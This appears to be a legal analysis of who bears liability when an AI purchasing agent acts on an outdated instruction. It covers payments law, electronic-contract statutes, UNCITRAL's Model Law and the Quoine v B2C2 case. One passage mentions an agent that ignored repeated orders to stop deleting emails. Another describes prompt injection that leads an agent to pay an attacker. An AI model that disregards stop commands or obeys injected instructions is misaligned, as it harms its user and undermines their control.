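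Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), the medical staff and the hospital's nursing and pharmacy leaders must approve each standing order. The order must follow nationally recognised, evidence-based guidelines, and the same group must regularly review its "continuing usefulness and safety". Whenever staff use the order for a patient, the practitioner who ordered the treatment, or another practitioner responsible for that patient's care, must promptly date, time and authenticate it in the patient's record. A neighbouring section, 482.23, allows staff to give drugs under standing orders only if the orders meet these conditions.

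The regulation lets hospitals decide how often to review standing orders, but Section 482.23 requires a review at least once every three years for policies that let some outpatient departments work without a registered nurse present. Standing orders also have no fixed expiry date. The people who approved one can withdraw it, and a doctor can normally countermand it for a particular patient.

The signature records who took responsibility, but it can come after the treatment. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, explains in a letter that paperwork should not delay an emergency response. If the shop followed a similar practice, a named employee would have to sign for the September order soon after the agent placed it, and might notice the recall in time to pull the bottles from sale.

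Who compensates a patient injured by an outdated order depends mostly on state negligence law, not on the regulation. Under negligence law, a hospital is usually liable for its employees' carelessness as well as its own. A hospital that skipped its reviews would find it harder to argue that it had taken reasonable care.

### How much of this fits an AI agent

| | Regular payments | Good-till-cancelled orders | Hospital standing orders |
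|---|---|---|---|
| Who may give the order | The consumer, in a signed authorisation | The customer, through a broker | Medical staff with nursing and pharmacy leaders |
| How to cancel it | Tell the bank three business days ahead | Tell the broker before it goes through | The people who approved it withdraw it |
| When it lapses | No fixed date | At the broker's limit | No fixed date |
| Who bears a wrong execution | The bank or the company, if the consumer reports it in time | The broker for breaking the terms, the customer for a bad price | Whoever negligence law holds liable |
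| What needs checking | Changes in the amount | Dividends, splits and the best available price | Usefulness and safety |

In all three fields, the law keeps the instruction narrow and makes a person or institution answerable for carrying it out. The amount of checking it requires roughly follows how much judgement the work takes. A bank paying a fixed monthly sum exercises almost no judgement, so the law requires only notices and an easy way to cancel. A nurse has to decide whether a patient meets the criteria, and the order could do serious harm, so senior staff must keep reviewing it and a practitioner must sign for each use. By that logic, an AI agent pursuing a loosely worded goal should be checked at least as much as the nurse, but none of these rules requires any checking of AI agents.

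Expiry would be the easiest feature to copy, because software can apply a date without interpreting anything, and some proposals for AI agents would require one. Instructions can also be narrow. If the shop owner had named the supplier, the product and the quantity, the instruction would have been nearly as precise as a stock order. But people use AI agents partly to avoid spelling everything out. *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, gives the example of a user who asks for a weekend in Miami "under $700" and also asks for "that fancy carry-on bag" seen the other day. The user gives no price for the bag and doesn't make clear whether it comes out of the $700.

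Review is hard to carry over to an AI agent. The shop owner could have reread the January instruction in July and seen nothing wrong, because the fault was in the product. A useful review would have had to include a search for recalls. Hospitals partly solve this by including pharmacists in the review, who are likely to hear when a drug turns out to be dangerous. A small shop may have nobody in that position. The agent could run the search itself, but only if the owner asked for it or the vendor built it in.

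### Whether "keep purchases under $2,000" authorises a payment

Consumers increasingly let AI agents spend from their bank accounts. *AI Agents Can Move Money* (Jaupi, 2026) quotes Chanté Eliaszadeh, a lawyer who specialises in AI and blockchain, as saying that "nobody knows yet" how an instruction such as "keep purchases under $2,000" fits Regulation E's rules on authorised payments. The answer determines whether the bank or the customer bears a loss. Consumers generally bear the full loss from an authorised transfer, but their liability for an unauthorised one is usually limited to $50 or $500 if they report it promptly enough.

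Section 1005.10 is little help, because a shopping agent's purchases seldom recur at regular intervals. The consumer therefore has no right under that section to 10 days' notice of a changed amount or to stop a payment three days ahead. Even if the agent did make regular payments, it would be hard to show that the instruction met the section's standard of clarity. It names no payee or date, and the $2,000 limit could apply to each purchase or to the total, so it is unclear whether three $900 purchases would exceed it. "Anything up to $2,000" is also not much like the range of a household's gas bills.

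Under the main test, in section 1005.2(m), a transfer is unauthorised if a person other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit from it. But if the consumer gave that person an "access device", such as a card or password, the transfer counts as authorised until the consumer tells the bank that the person may no longer make transfers. This holds even if the person exceeds their instructions, so someone who lends a nephew a debit card for groceries bears the cost if he buys a television.

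The law firm Goodwin thinks the same goes for software. Its *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) calls the position between user and bank "largely settled". Users who share their credentials with a person or an AI agent have to accept the consequences, unless the bank broke its own security procedures or had been told that the user had withdrawn permission.

For ordinary mistakes, that is probably right, even though the regulation defines a person as a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. If the agent is only the consumer's tool, the consumer initiated the transfer, so it was not unauthorised. If the vendor that runs the agent initiated it, the exception applies because the vendor is a person to whom the consumer gave access. The consumer loses either way. If the goods arrive and the consumer keeps them, the bank can also argue that the consumer benefited.

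Someone who gave an instruction in January and no longer wants the goods in September has an especially weak claim, because a private change of mind does not end an agent's authority.

The argument is weaker where the user never shares a password. The regulation defines an access device as a means of access that the consumer can use to make transfers. Some newer payment systems issue a digital token that only the agent can use, and a consumer could argue that such a token falls outside the definition. If the consumer were right, the exception would not apply, and the outcome would depend on whether the vendor had actual authority on the day of the payment. For an old instruction, that would raise the same questions about notice and changed circumstances that arise in agency law with a human purchasing manager.

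The law is least settled on fraud. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or message, and an agent that reads them may send the attacker money. Eliaszadeh told Jaupi that a court could treat this like theft of a customer's credentials, which would make the payment unauthorised, or could hold that the customer had supplied the means of access by connecting the agent. The comparison with theft seems better, because the customer gave access to the agent, not to the attacker, and got nothing for the money. Goodwin's rule is better suited to an agent that misjudges its task than to one that a stranger has taken over. But Eliaszadeh says no regulator or court has decided the question.

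The rules on cancellation may also surprise people. Under agency law, telling an agent to stop ends its authority, but under the exception in Regulation E, the consumer must tell the bank. If Summer Yue's agent had been making payments instead of deleting emails, Yue could have ordered it to stop three times and still been liable to the bank for what it spent afterwards.

Credit cards come under a different rule, Regulation Z. The payments company Chargeflow (2026) says that authority under this rule includes "implied or apparent authority", and that nobody has yet tested how this applies to AI agents.

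### What banks and regulators did in 2026

Banks are already addressing this question in their customer agreements. On 24 November 2026, Wells Fargo added a section on AI agents to its online access agreement, which covers about 70 million digital customers. Under the section's central clause, quoted by Faisal (2026) in *Wells Fargo's New Rule*, an agent's transactions "are deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you". Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, reports from Sweden that several of the largest US banks tightened their terms at about the same time. Vendors' terms also shift losses to the user. Jaupi cites the terms for AgentKit, a toolkit from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, which state that an agent's actions "are not acts of Coinbase".

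The Electronic Fund Transfer Act does not let a bank's contract waive the rights the Act gives consumers. If a transfer is unauthorised under the regulation, a clause that "deems" it authorised should therefore not deprive the consumer of protection. The clause could still discourage people from complaining, and it has more effect on business accounts such as the shop's, which the Act doesn't cover.

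Regulators had given little direct guidance by early December. In April, two federal banking agencies revised their guidance on how banks should manage model risk, but they said generative and agentic AI "are not within the scope of this guidance", according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. In November, Chargeflow found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents retail banks, concluded after a symposium with technology companies, merchants and consumer advocates that the 1978 Act had "an Uncertain Application to Agentic Payments".

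Other officials have taken positions without settling the question of who is liable. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that businesses using AI agents cannot abdicate responsibility when something goes wrong, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026). His statement concerns companies that deploy agents and doesn't address whether a bank should refund a customer. A New York enforcement attorney went further at a banking conference in November, arguing that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). In December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators were examining whether banks' liability terms for AI agents were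 unfair.

The New York attorney's proposal would require someone to establish what the instructions were. As PYMNTS notes, a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. A monthly gas payment has a signed authorisation that records the instructions, but the only record of an AI agent's instructions may be a sentence the user typed months earlier into another company's app. Even a successful claim against the bank only returns the money, and the seller can still argue that the user agreed to buy the goods.

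## Who is bound by a contract that an agent makes later

A contract normally needs an offer and an acceptance. On 15 September, nobody at the shop made an offer in the ordinary sense, but its purchasing agent sent the supplier an order for 400 bottles. If the supplier's software accepted the order, the two businesses agreed on a $4,800 sale without any person knowing. Legislatures dealt with this situation well before AI agents existed, because companies' computers have exchanged purchase orders for decades. Their statutes treat the software as a tool of the business that uses it, and set no limit on how long ago the business started running it.

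### The American statutes

The main American text is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute from the Uniform Law Commission, a body of state-appointed lawyers, judges and professors. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also applies in New York. Under that act, a contract does not fail merely because "electronic agents" helped to form it, as long as their action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

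UETA defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means used independently to start or respond to an action, without review by an individual. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* points out that this definition covers automated procurement as well as newer AI shopping agents. Despite the name, the drafters' official comment describes an electronic agent as a tool.

Section 14 covers contracts formed through electronic agents. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14* lets two electronic agents form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. A second rule covers a person who deals with an electronic agent, such as a shopper using a website's checkout. Ohio's version, in Trellis' *Automated transaction contracts terms*, includes a third rule that leaves the contract's terms to ordinary law. The drafters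 reasoned that the intention a contract requires comes from programming and using the machine. On that view, what the owner intended in January is enough for a contract the agent makes in September.

Section 9, not section 14, determines whose contract it is. An electronic record or signature is attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person", in the wording of the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 9*. Anyone may prove this in any manner, for example by showing that a password or other security procedure worked. This test is nearly circular, and the drafters' examples are more useful. In one, a business has programmed its computer to order goods when inventory data fall within set parameters, and the computer issues a purchase order bearing the business's name. The order is the business's own act. The shop's arrangement is the same, except that it uses an AI.

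The AI makes some difference. The computer in the example applied a fixed rule, so the business knew what it would do. The purchasing agent interprets a sentence, and the model that interprets it changed in March. The comment also attributes a record to the person operating or programming the machine, without specifying which. In 1999, the operator and the programmer were usually on the same side of the transaction, but now the shop operates the agent and the vendor programs it. A court would very probably attribute the order to the shop, since the order carried the shop's name and the vendor had no use for 400 bottles of cleaning fluid, but the wording of section 9 doesn't settle the question.

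Under Section 9, the effect of an attributed record also depends on the context and surrounding circumstances at the time of its creation, execution or adoption. The relevant record is the September order, not the January instruction, so the context includes the recall. The order is still the shop's act, but the owner can cite the recall when arguing about the order's legal effect.

UETA applies only if both parties have agreed to deal electronically. A court can infer that from their conduct, and months of electronic orders would be good evidence. Under the UCC, a sale of goods for $500 or more generally needs a signed record, and UETA allows an electronic order bearing the shop's name to serve as one. This helps the supplier prove the sale, but UETA does not cover the UCC's rules on cheques and funds transfers, so it does not determine whether a bank was right to pay for it.

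### Errors, and the search for a revision

Section 10 lets an individual escape the effect of an error made while dealing with another party's electronic agent, if the software gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it. A typical case is a shopper who types 1,000 instead of 100 on a website that has no confirmation page. The shopper must report the error promptly after learning of it, take reasonable steps to return the goods, and not have used or benefited from them. The seller cannot remove this right by contract.

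The Future of Privacy Forum reads the section more broadly, as a risk for any company whose shopping agent buys things without giving the user a chance to correct errors. It links this risk to the confirmation prompts and purchase limits that many companies have added. The drafters' comment does not support that reading. According to the comment, the right applies only to errors made by a human being, and the parties' agreed security procedures or the general law of mistake govern errors made by the electronic agent itself. Section 10 also concerns errors in transmissions between the parties to a transaction, and the vendor of a purchasing agent is not usually a party to the purchase.

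The broader reading works better when the seller supplies the agent. Suppose a customer tells Amazon's assistant to buy a T-shirt from Amazon at $150, meaning $15. The customer has made an error in dealing with the other party's software, and may not discover it until the shirt arrives months later. The duty to report the error promptly starts only when the customer discovers it, so the delay does not breach that duty. But if the customer could have corrected the price in the app at any time in those months, Amazon could argue that it gave ample opportunity for correction.

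None of this helps the shop owner, who typed exactly what they meant on 10 January. The instruction became unwise when the manufacturer recalled the fluid in June, and section 10 has no rule for a correct instruction that has gone out of date. The shop also resold the bottles, so it has benefited from them. The owner would have to rely on the law of mistake, which depends largely on what the supplier knew.

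There is little sign that AI agents have prompted a revision of UETA. The Uniform Law Commission's *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)* (2026) lists two new drafting committees and five study committees, on subjects ranging from deed fraud to the ownership of pets after a divorce. None deals with UETA or AI agents. The closest is a joint project with the American Law Institute on losses from fraudulent cheques and wire transfers. The announcement covers only new committees, so an existing one could still take up the subject.

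### Article 7 of the UNCITRAL Model Law

The Model Law on Automated Contracting, a newer text from the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), does more to identify the person behind an automated act. UNCITRAL adopted it in July 2024, and the UN General Assembly recommended it to all states that December. It has no legal force until a state enacts it.

The Model Law (UNCITRAL, 2024) expressly includes "non-deterministic" systems, which can produce different outputs from the same input. Article 5, like UETA's section 14, provides that the absence of human review is not enough to invalidate a contract. Article 6 adds that an action is not invalid merely because it depends on information that changes over time. A stock count is such information, so the owner's inability to know in January when or whether the order would go out does not by itself invalidate it.

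Article 7 deals with attribution in four paragraphs, and UNCITRAL (2025) explains them in an official guide.

**An agreed procedure comes first.** If the parties to a contract have agreed how to attribute automated actions, that procedure applies between them. They might set it out in a framework contract or accept the rules of a trading platform they both use. The shop and the supplier could agree that an order counts as the shop's only if it carries a code that the owner renews every three months. The procedure can cover an order even though there is no sale until someone accepts it.

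**Otherwise, the action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose.** The guide describes this as the person with the strongest link to the action, which a court should determine objectively in light of all the circumstances. It gives five factors that may be relevant:

- who deployed the system
- who controlled its operational parameters and the action
- who gained from the action
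- the nature and purpose of the contract
- trade usages and the parties' established practices.

Nearly all of this suggests that the order is the shop's. The owner put the agent to work, chose the 200-bottle trigger and the $5,000 limit, and received the fluid, which is something a shop would normally buy. If the supplier had filled earlier orders in the same way, that past practice would also suggest the order is the shop's. The vendor controlled which model interpreted the instruction, and used that control in March. But according to the guide, users can be expected to rely on systems that other companies run and that users can do little to reprogram, so the vendor's control is a weak reason to treat the order as the vendor's.

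The guide doesn't rank the factors, and they could conflict. For example, a free shopping agent might choose both the product and the seller, and earn its vendor a commission on each sale. The vendor would have much of the control and some of the gain. But the customer would still have wanted and received the goods, so a court would probably attribute the purchase to the customer, though with less confidence than in the shop's case.

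The guide's most important statement for old instructions is that the user need not be aware of the individual operations that follow from their interaction with the system. A court also does not have to establish the user's state of mind. An owner who had forgotten the January instruction would still be the person using the agent in September.

But a long interval can change who that person is. If the owner sold the business in July and left the agent running, the buyer would control the settings and receive the bottles by September, perhaps without ever having heard of the instruction. The factors would favour attributing the order to the buyer. If an employee had set up the task and later moved to another job, the employer's control and gain would count in the same way. According to the guide, Article 7 does not displace agency law, so an employee whom a court treated as the user might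 still have been acting for the employer.

**An unexpected outcome does not prevent attribution.** If the agent had ordered 4,000 bottles instead of 400, the shop could not disown the order just because nobody expected it. It would have to seek a remedy under other rules, such as the law of mistake or the optional Article 8, which stops the other party from relying on certain unexpected actions.

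**The Model Law leaves liability to other law.** The final paragraph preserves any rule on the legal consequences of attributing an action to someone. The guide describes attribution as ordinarily a first step towards liability. A court that attributes the September order to the shop must still apply contract law to decide whether the shop owes $4,800, less, or nothing. Because the Model Law concerns contracts, attributing the purchase to the shop does not establish that the shop must compensate the customer whom the fluid injured.

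Article 7 also does not cover some matters of proof, such as whether a message came from the shop's system or from an impostor. An owner who says a hacker sent the order is therefore raising a different issue from one who says the agent behaved strangely.

### Which states have enacted it

UNCITRAL's overview of 1 September 2026 lists no enactment of the Model Law. This is weak evidence that there are none, because the table in UNCITRAL (2026) includes model laws only up to 2022 and has no column for the 2024 text.

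In May 2026, the Parliament of Mauritius passed *The Electronic Transactions (Amendment) Act 2026*, which recognises contracts made by automated systems even if no person reviewed the individual actions. The Act also lets people withdraw some input errors, on terms similar to UETA's section 10, but it has no rule like Article 7 for identifying the person behind an automated action. Its amendments take effect only on dates that the government fixes by proclamation.

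The Commonwealth may lead more states to follow. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* reports that the Commonwealth adopted a new model law in September 2025 to help its members catch up with UNCITRAL's later texts. Its 2002 predecessor helped members enact UNCITRAL's 1996 model law on electronic commerce, which is now in use in more than 100 jurisdictions. The 2024 text could spread as widely, but probably not soon. Until then, who is bound by a cross-border sale may depend on which country's law governs it. In *From Code to Consent*, Kern regards these differences as an obstacle to using AI in international supply chains.

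### The European Law Institute's rules and draft terms

In 2025, the European Law Institute (ELI), an independent organisation of lawyers and academics, adopted model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts. It is drafting another text for businesses. Like UNCITRAL's text, the model rules are a proposal to legislators. They cover the effect of the contracts the assistant makes with sellers, and also the contract under which the consumer obtains the assistant from its supplier, which UNCITRAL's text leaves to other law.

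The business text is a set of contract terms that companies could use without waiting for legislation. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft dated 28 May, which ELI's governing bodies had not yet approved. UNCITRAL is collaborating on the project. At its summer session, the commission told its secretariat to work with ELI on such terms, according to *Notes from UNCITRAL* (ICLRC, 2026), a report by observers from a Russian legal research centre.

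Under the draft, two businesses can sign a framework agreement for their future automated dealings and limit it by period, amount or purpose. If the shop and the supplier had limited theirs to six months from 10 January, the September order would have fallen outside it. But the general law applies to orders outside the agreement, and under UETA the September order could still bind the shop. The parties would do better to state in the agreement that orders placed after the period have no effect.

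The draft also lets the parties list the particular systems they may use, set technical or functional requirements, or allow any suitable system. A list is risky for a standing instruction. If the agreement had named the vendor's product and its January model, every order after March would have come from an unlisted system, perhaps without the owner's knowledge. Depending on which option the parties had chosen, the agreement would not cover those orders, the shop would be in breach, or the shop would bear the orders' legal effects and also compensate the supplier for any loss.

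The draft's basic term on attribution resembles Article 7 in that each party bears the legal effects of what its own system does. The draft also offers four ways of treating an "unexpected outcome", which are more generous to the user than Article 7.

| Option | Position of the shop after an unexpected order | Notice to the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| A | It does not bear the legal effects | None required |
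| B | It can object, and the two parties may agree to release it | Prompt notice of the objection |
| C | It can reject the order or choose to accept it | Prompt notice either way |
| D | It can reject the order | Without prompt notice, the order stands |

Whether the September order was unexpected depends on which definition the parties choose. Under one definition, an order is unexpected if it departs from the parameters or objectives the user set. The September order met both of the owner's limits, so it would probably count as expected. The second definition is based on the parameters and purposes in the contract, and would help the owner only if the contract excluded recalled goods or had some similar restriction. The third is based on what the parties could reasonably expect. The owner would argue that nobody expects a shop to order a recalled chemical. The supplier could reply that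 people should expect such an order from a system that tracks only the stock count.

The notice requirements are also hard on someone who has stopped paying attention. An owner who first looks into the order in October, after selling the bottles, will struggle to show that they gave prompt notice. The terms bind only the businesses that agree to them, so they would not affect the injured customer's rights.

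### The September order

In the running example, the shop and the supplier have no such agreement, so the supplier would rely on the general law. Under UETA, it would produce the electronic order, show that it came from the shop's account, and note that section 14 does not require anyone at the shop to have known about the order. The shop is probably bound, and Article 7 would lead to the same result in a country that had enacted it. The shop's best remaining arguments concern the supplier's knowledge of the recall and the condition of the fluid.

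Reselling the bottles made it harder for the shop to refuse payment. Under the UCC, a buyer who treats goods as its own has generally accepted them and must pay the contract price. The buyer can still claim damages if the goods were defective, and a merchant who sells goods usually implicitly promises that they are fit for their ordinary purpose. But the buyer must tell the seller about a defect within a reasonable time after it discovered the defect or should have discovered it. An owner who gave notice only when the customer's claim arrived the following April might be too late, because the recall was already public in June and the injury happened in October.

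The supplier can collect its $4,800 without proving that the agent worked properly, and the owner can then try to recover the loss from the agent's vendor. UNCITRAL's guide confirms that Article 7 leaves such claims intact, whether they concern the system's design, its configuration or the way the vendor ran it. Their success depends largely on the disclaimers in the vendor's contract, although the Future of Privacy Forum notes that a court might refuse to enforce a disclaimer as unconscionable if it shifts all responsibility to the user. The vendor would also argue that its agent did what the owner had asked, at a price below the owner's limit. To win a contract claim, the owner would probably need to show that the vendor had promised more, such as checking for recalls before each order.

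## Whose knowledge counts, and at what moment

The shop's best remaining argument against paying for the September order is that the supplier knew of the recall. But if the supplier's software accepted the order, nobody at either business was considering the cleaning fluid purchase on 15 September. Fraud, insider trading and some kinds of defamation also depend on what a person knew or intended. A court that applies such a rule to a delayed act has to decide whose knowledge or intent to examine, and on what date.

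The leading case comes from Singapore and concerns a price that a programmer chose in 2016 and two strangers paid in 2017.

### A price nobody expected to be paid

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also traded there as a market maker, constantly offering to buy and sell so that customers could always find someone to trade with. B2C2, an English company, was also a market maker there, on a smaller scale. One of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had written almost all of its trading software.

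The Singapore International Commercial Court's *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019) explains how the software set its prices. The software took the 20 best offers on each side of the exchange's order book, ignored very small ones, and calculated a price from the rest. Boonen realised that the book might one day be empty. He could have made the program stop then, but he wanted it to run without supervision, so he gave it a fallback or "deep" price. He first set the price for selling ether at a very high number of bitcoin, then at 50, and finally at 10. The market rate in April 2017 was about 0.04 bitcoin. Boonen testified that the price had to be one at which B2C2 "would not regret" a sale.

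On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update its market-making program. The program could no longer read prices from other exchanges, so it stopped placing orders. Quoine had also disabled the alert that would have revealed the fault. Because Quoine did about 98% of the market making, the order book emptied over the next six days.

Late on 19 April, because the order book was thin, the exchange's software treated two customers as unable to cover their ether loans and began buying ether for them at the best price available. It used up the offers near the market rate, then some at up to 1 bitcoin per ether, and shortly before midnight it reached B2C2's offers at about 10. The software did not check whether the customers could pay. One of them, Pulsar, had about 13.5 bitcoin in its account, and the exchange debited more than 3,000. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for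 309 ether worth about 12 bitcoin at the market rate. The Singapore International Commercial Court counted seven trades in its summary of the case, while the appeal judges counted 13.

At 6:15 the next morning, Boonen emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades that day and took the bitcoin back. B2C2 sued, relying on a term in Quoine's user agreement that made a filled order "irreversible". Quoine had posted a notice in March saying that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the courts held that the notice had not become part of the agreement. Quoine's main defence was that the trades resulted from a mistake.

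### The programmer's knowledge

A unilateral mistake is one that only one party to a contract makes. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) sets out two forms of the defence of unilateral mistake. At common law, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a term and the other actually knew it. In equity, a more flexible body of rules, a court can set the contract aside if the other party ought to have known of the mistake and acted unconscionably. Both forms require the court to examine somebody's knowledge, but no human took part in the trades in *Quoine*.

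Quoine asked the courts to consider what the parties would have known if they had met on a trading floor on 19 April. The trial judge thought this artificial, because the parties had chosen to trade without meeting or reviewing anything. He looked instead at what Boonen knew when writing the relevant part of the program.

Four of the five appeal judges agreed but extended the period. They held that the knowledge of the programmer, or of the person running the program, counts from the time of programming until the contract is formed. Otherwise, someone could write a program innocently, discover later that it was profiting from other people's mistakes, and leave it running.

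The majority therefore asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the deep price, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. They accepted the trial judge's finding that he did not. Boonen had thought such a trade unlikely and had chosen the price mainly to protect B2C2 against unexpected events. He had changed the program on 13 April, the day of Quoine's error, but the trial judge accepted that this was a coincidence. There was no evidence that anyone at B2C2 noticed the order book emptying. Boonen's email did not count because it showed only what he thought after the contracts were formed.

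B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract. The trial judge awarded damages rather than the bitcoin because its price had risen so much that returning the coins would have caused Quoine substantial hardship.

Another part of the majority's reasoning is less helpful to people with old instructions. The majority held that the customers had wrongly assumed the exchange would work properly, but had made no mistake about a term of the contracts. At common law, a mistaken assumption about the circumstances doesn't make a contract void, even if the other party knows of it. When an instruction goes out of date, the mistake is nearly always of this kind. The shop's order stated the right product, quantity and price, but the owner wrongly assumed that the fluid was still safe to sell.

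American law is more generous on this point. Under section 153 of the American Law Institute's Restatement of Contracts, a party can escape a contract because of a mistake about a "basic assumption" if the mistake has a material effect and the other party had reason to know of it. A supplier that had received the recall notice would have had reason to know that a shop ordering 400 bottles had not heard about the recall. But this doesn't apply if the mistaken party bore the risk of the mistake. Under section 154, people bear that risk if they know they have only limited knowledge of the facts and treat it as enough. The supplier would argue that this describes anyone who leaves an agent to buy chemicals for eight months without checking on it. The owner could answer that they never considered the limits of their knowledge, so they didn't decide to take a chance.

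### The dissent

The fifth appeal judge, Jonathan Mance, would have let Quoine undo the trades. He objected that the majority's test meant judging the contracts in advance and in the abstract. Unless Boonen could foresee the future, he could have had the required knowledge only if every possible sale at 10 bitcoin was bound to be a mistake. The test therefore left out the state of the market on the night of the trades, which is usually the best evidence of a pricing error.

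Mance would have asked what any reasonable trader who knew what was happening would have thought. The answer was easy, because Boonen had recognised a breakdown as soon as he saw the trades. Mance called computers "outworkers, not overlords", and said that people who use them do not accept every result of an obvious malfunction. He noted that the same problem could arise without carelessness if a mouse ate through a cable.

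The majority replied, in effect, that the parties could have bargained for a right to review the trades and had not done so. That is a fair point about two professional trading firms, but a weaker one about the customers, whose purchases the exchange forced through without contacting them. On these facts, the dissent seems more persuasive, because it reaches the result that everyone involved would have expected on reading the trades the next morning.

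Even so, Mance's approach might not help the shop. He would have made the contracts voidable, not void, so that a court could refuse to undo them when other people had acquired rights or the other side would suffer. B2C2's software had sold nearly a third of the bitcoin on other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades, although nobody argued that this prevented a reversal. The shop has sold its bottles to customers and cannot return them. An owner who discovered the order on 16 September, with the boxes still sealed, would have a much better case.

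### When the program interprets a goal

The majority's rule depends on the software being deterministic. The Singapore Court of Appeal defined a deterministic program as one that always produces the same output from the same input and does only what its programmer told it to do, as if these were the same property. If a program has the second property, it makes sense to trace a strange price back to the person who chose it.

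An engineer can remove most of the randomness from a language model, so that it nearly always gives the same answer to the same question, and still have no idea what that answer will be. Whose knowledge counts depends on whether a person chose the response, not on whether the software would repeat it. Boonen chose the number 10, but nobody at the shop or the vendor chose how the purchasing agent would respond to a recall.

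The trial judge expected the law to develop for software that could be said to have "a mind of its own". Until it does, the people a court could treat as the "programmer" include the vendor's engineers, who wrote the agent's software, and the owner, who wrote the instruction. For an ordinary purchase, the owner is the better choice, because the owner knows what the instruction was for and can stop it, while the engineers know nothing about the shop or its stock. The owner is also the person running the program, whose knowledge the majority was prepared to consider. The vendor's knowledge would matter more if it had trained the agent to favour certain sellers, because the vendor would then have chosen that behaviour.

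Information that only the software has is a harder problem. Suppose the recall notice reached an inbox that the software reads and the owner doesn't. When a human agent learns something relevant to the job, the law generally treats the principal as knowing it too. If the software is only a tool, that rule does not apply. The UCC's rule for organisations comes closer. Under it, information affects a transaction once it reaches the individual conducting it, or once it would have reached them if the organisation had used due diligence. No individual conducted the September order, so a court would probably ask whether a diligent shop would have arranged for safety notices to reach a person. A shop that sends its supplier email to software alone would have trouble showing diligence.

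UNCITRAL considered adding a rule on state of mind to its Model Law on Automated Contracting. One suggestion was to look at the system's design and the circumstances in which a person put it into operation, and infer from these what that person intended or knew. The drafters dropped the idea because legal requirements vary so much, and left judges to identify the relevant factors in each case.

### Article 8 of the Model Law

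The Model Law includes an optional rule on unexpected automated actions. After Article 7 identifies the person behind an action, Article 8 can stop the other party from relying on it, but only if that person could not reasonably have expected the action and the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the person did not expect it. The parties can agree to exclude the rule.

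According to UNCITRAL's guide, a court applying Article 8 should judge what the first party could reasonably have expected at the time of the action, in light of all the circumstances. The article also covers a system that works as designed. Both points would have helped Quoine's customers, who could not reasonably have expected to pay 250 times the market rate. B2C2 would have had to argue that it could not be expected to know this while its staff were asleep. The guide refers to what a reasonable person "in the same situation" would have known, but does not explain whether that person is awake and watching the market. If that person is, Article 8 leads to much the same result as Mance's dissent.

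The shop's case is less clear because, as under the European Law Institute's draft terms, the answer depends on whether the action is described as restocking or as buying a recalled chemical. The guide reports a remark from the Model Law's drafting that favours the owner. On that view, an action is unexpected if the party, had it known of the action from the outset, would not have made the contract or would have insisted on fundamentally different terms. The owner would still have to show that the supplier should have realised the action was unexpected, as a supplier of cleaning products that had received the recall notice probably should have.

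### Trading plans and the date of adoption

American securities law deals with timing more directly. Insiders such as company executives may not trade on important information that the public doesn't have. Under the SEC's Rule 10b5-1, adopted in 2000, the usual test is whether the insider was aware of such information at the time of the trade. But insiders often have inside information, and some need to sell shares regularly. The rule therefore gives them a defence if they arranged the trade beforehand, when they had none.

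To qualify, a plan must fix the amount, price and date of the trades, or contain a formula, algorithm or computer program that determines them. The insider can instead leave the trades to someone else, such as a broker, as long as the insider keeps no influence over them and the other person doesn't have the inside information when making decisions. The insider must also act in good faith. If these conditions hold, a sale planned for September can go ahead even if the insider learns something in June that makes it look very profitable.

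People may be tempted to adopt a prearranged stock-trading plan when they already have inside information. Terren Peizer, the executive chairman of the health company Ontrak, adopted two such plans in 2021. According to the Justice Department, he adopted the first shortly after learning that Ontrak's relationship with its largest customer was in trouble. He adopted the second about an hour after Ontrak's chief negotiator confirmed that the customer would probably leave. Each time, he began selling shares on the next trading day. Six days after he adopted the second plan, Ontrak announced the loss of the customer, and its shares fell by more than 44%. Prosecutors said the sales avoided more than $12.5 million in losses. The case was the department's first insider-trading prosecution based entirely on the use of such plans. A jury convicted Peizer in June 2024, and a judge sentenced him to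 42 months in prison the following year.

By then, the SEC had made such timing much harder. Since February 2023, directors and officers have had to wait at least 90 days after adopting a plan before the first trade. If the company has not yet reported its results for the quarter in which they adopted the plan, they must wait until two business days after it does, up to 120 days in total. Other individuals must wait 30 days. Whatever an insider knew when adopting the plan will probably be public or out of date by the time trading begins.

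A long interval makes the insider's instruction safer because the plan is meant to keep new information from affecting the trade. The shop owner would have wanted new information to affect the order, so a long interval makes that instruction worse. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the insider's rule to purchases and treat the owner's innocence in January as a complete answer.

The rule's treatment of changes is more useful. Any change to the amount, price or timing of the trades counts as adopting a new plan, and the insider's knowledge is tested again on that date. Under a similar rule for purchasing agents, knowledge would have been tested again in March if the vendor's new model changed when or how much the agent bought.

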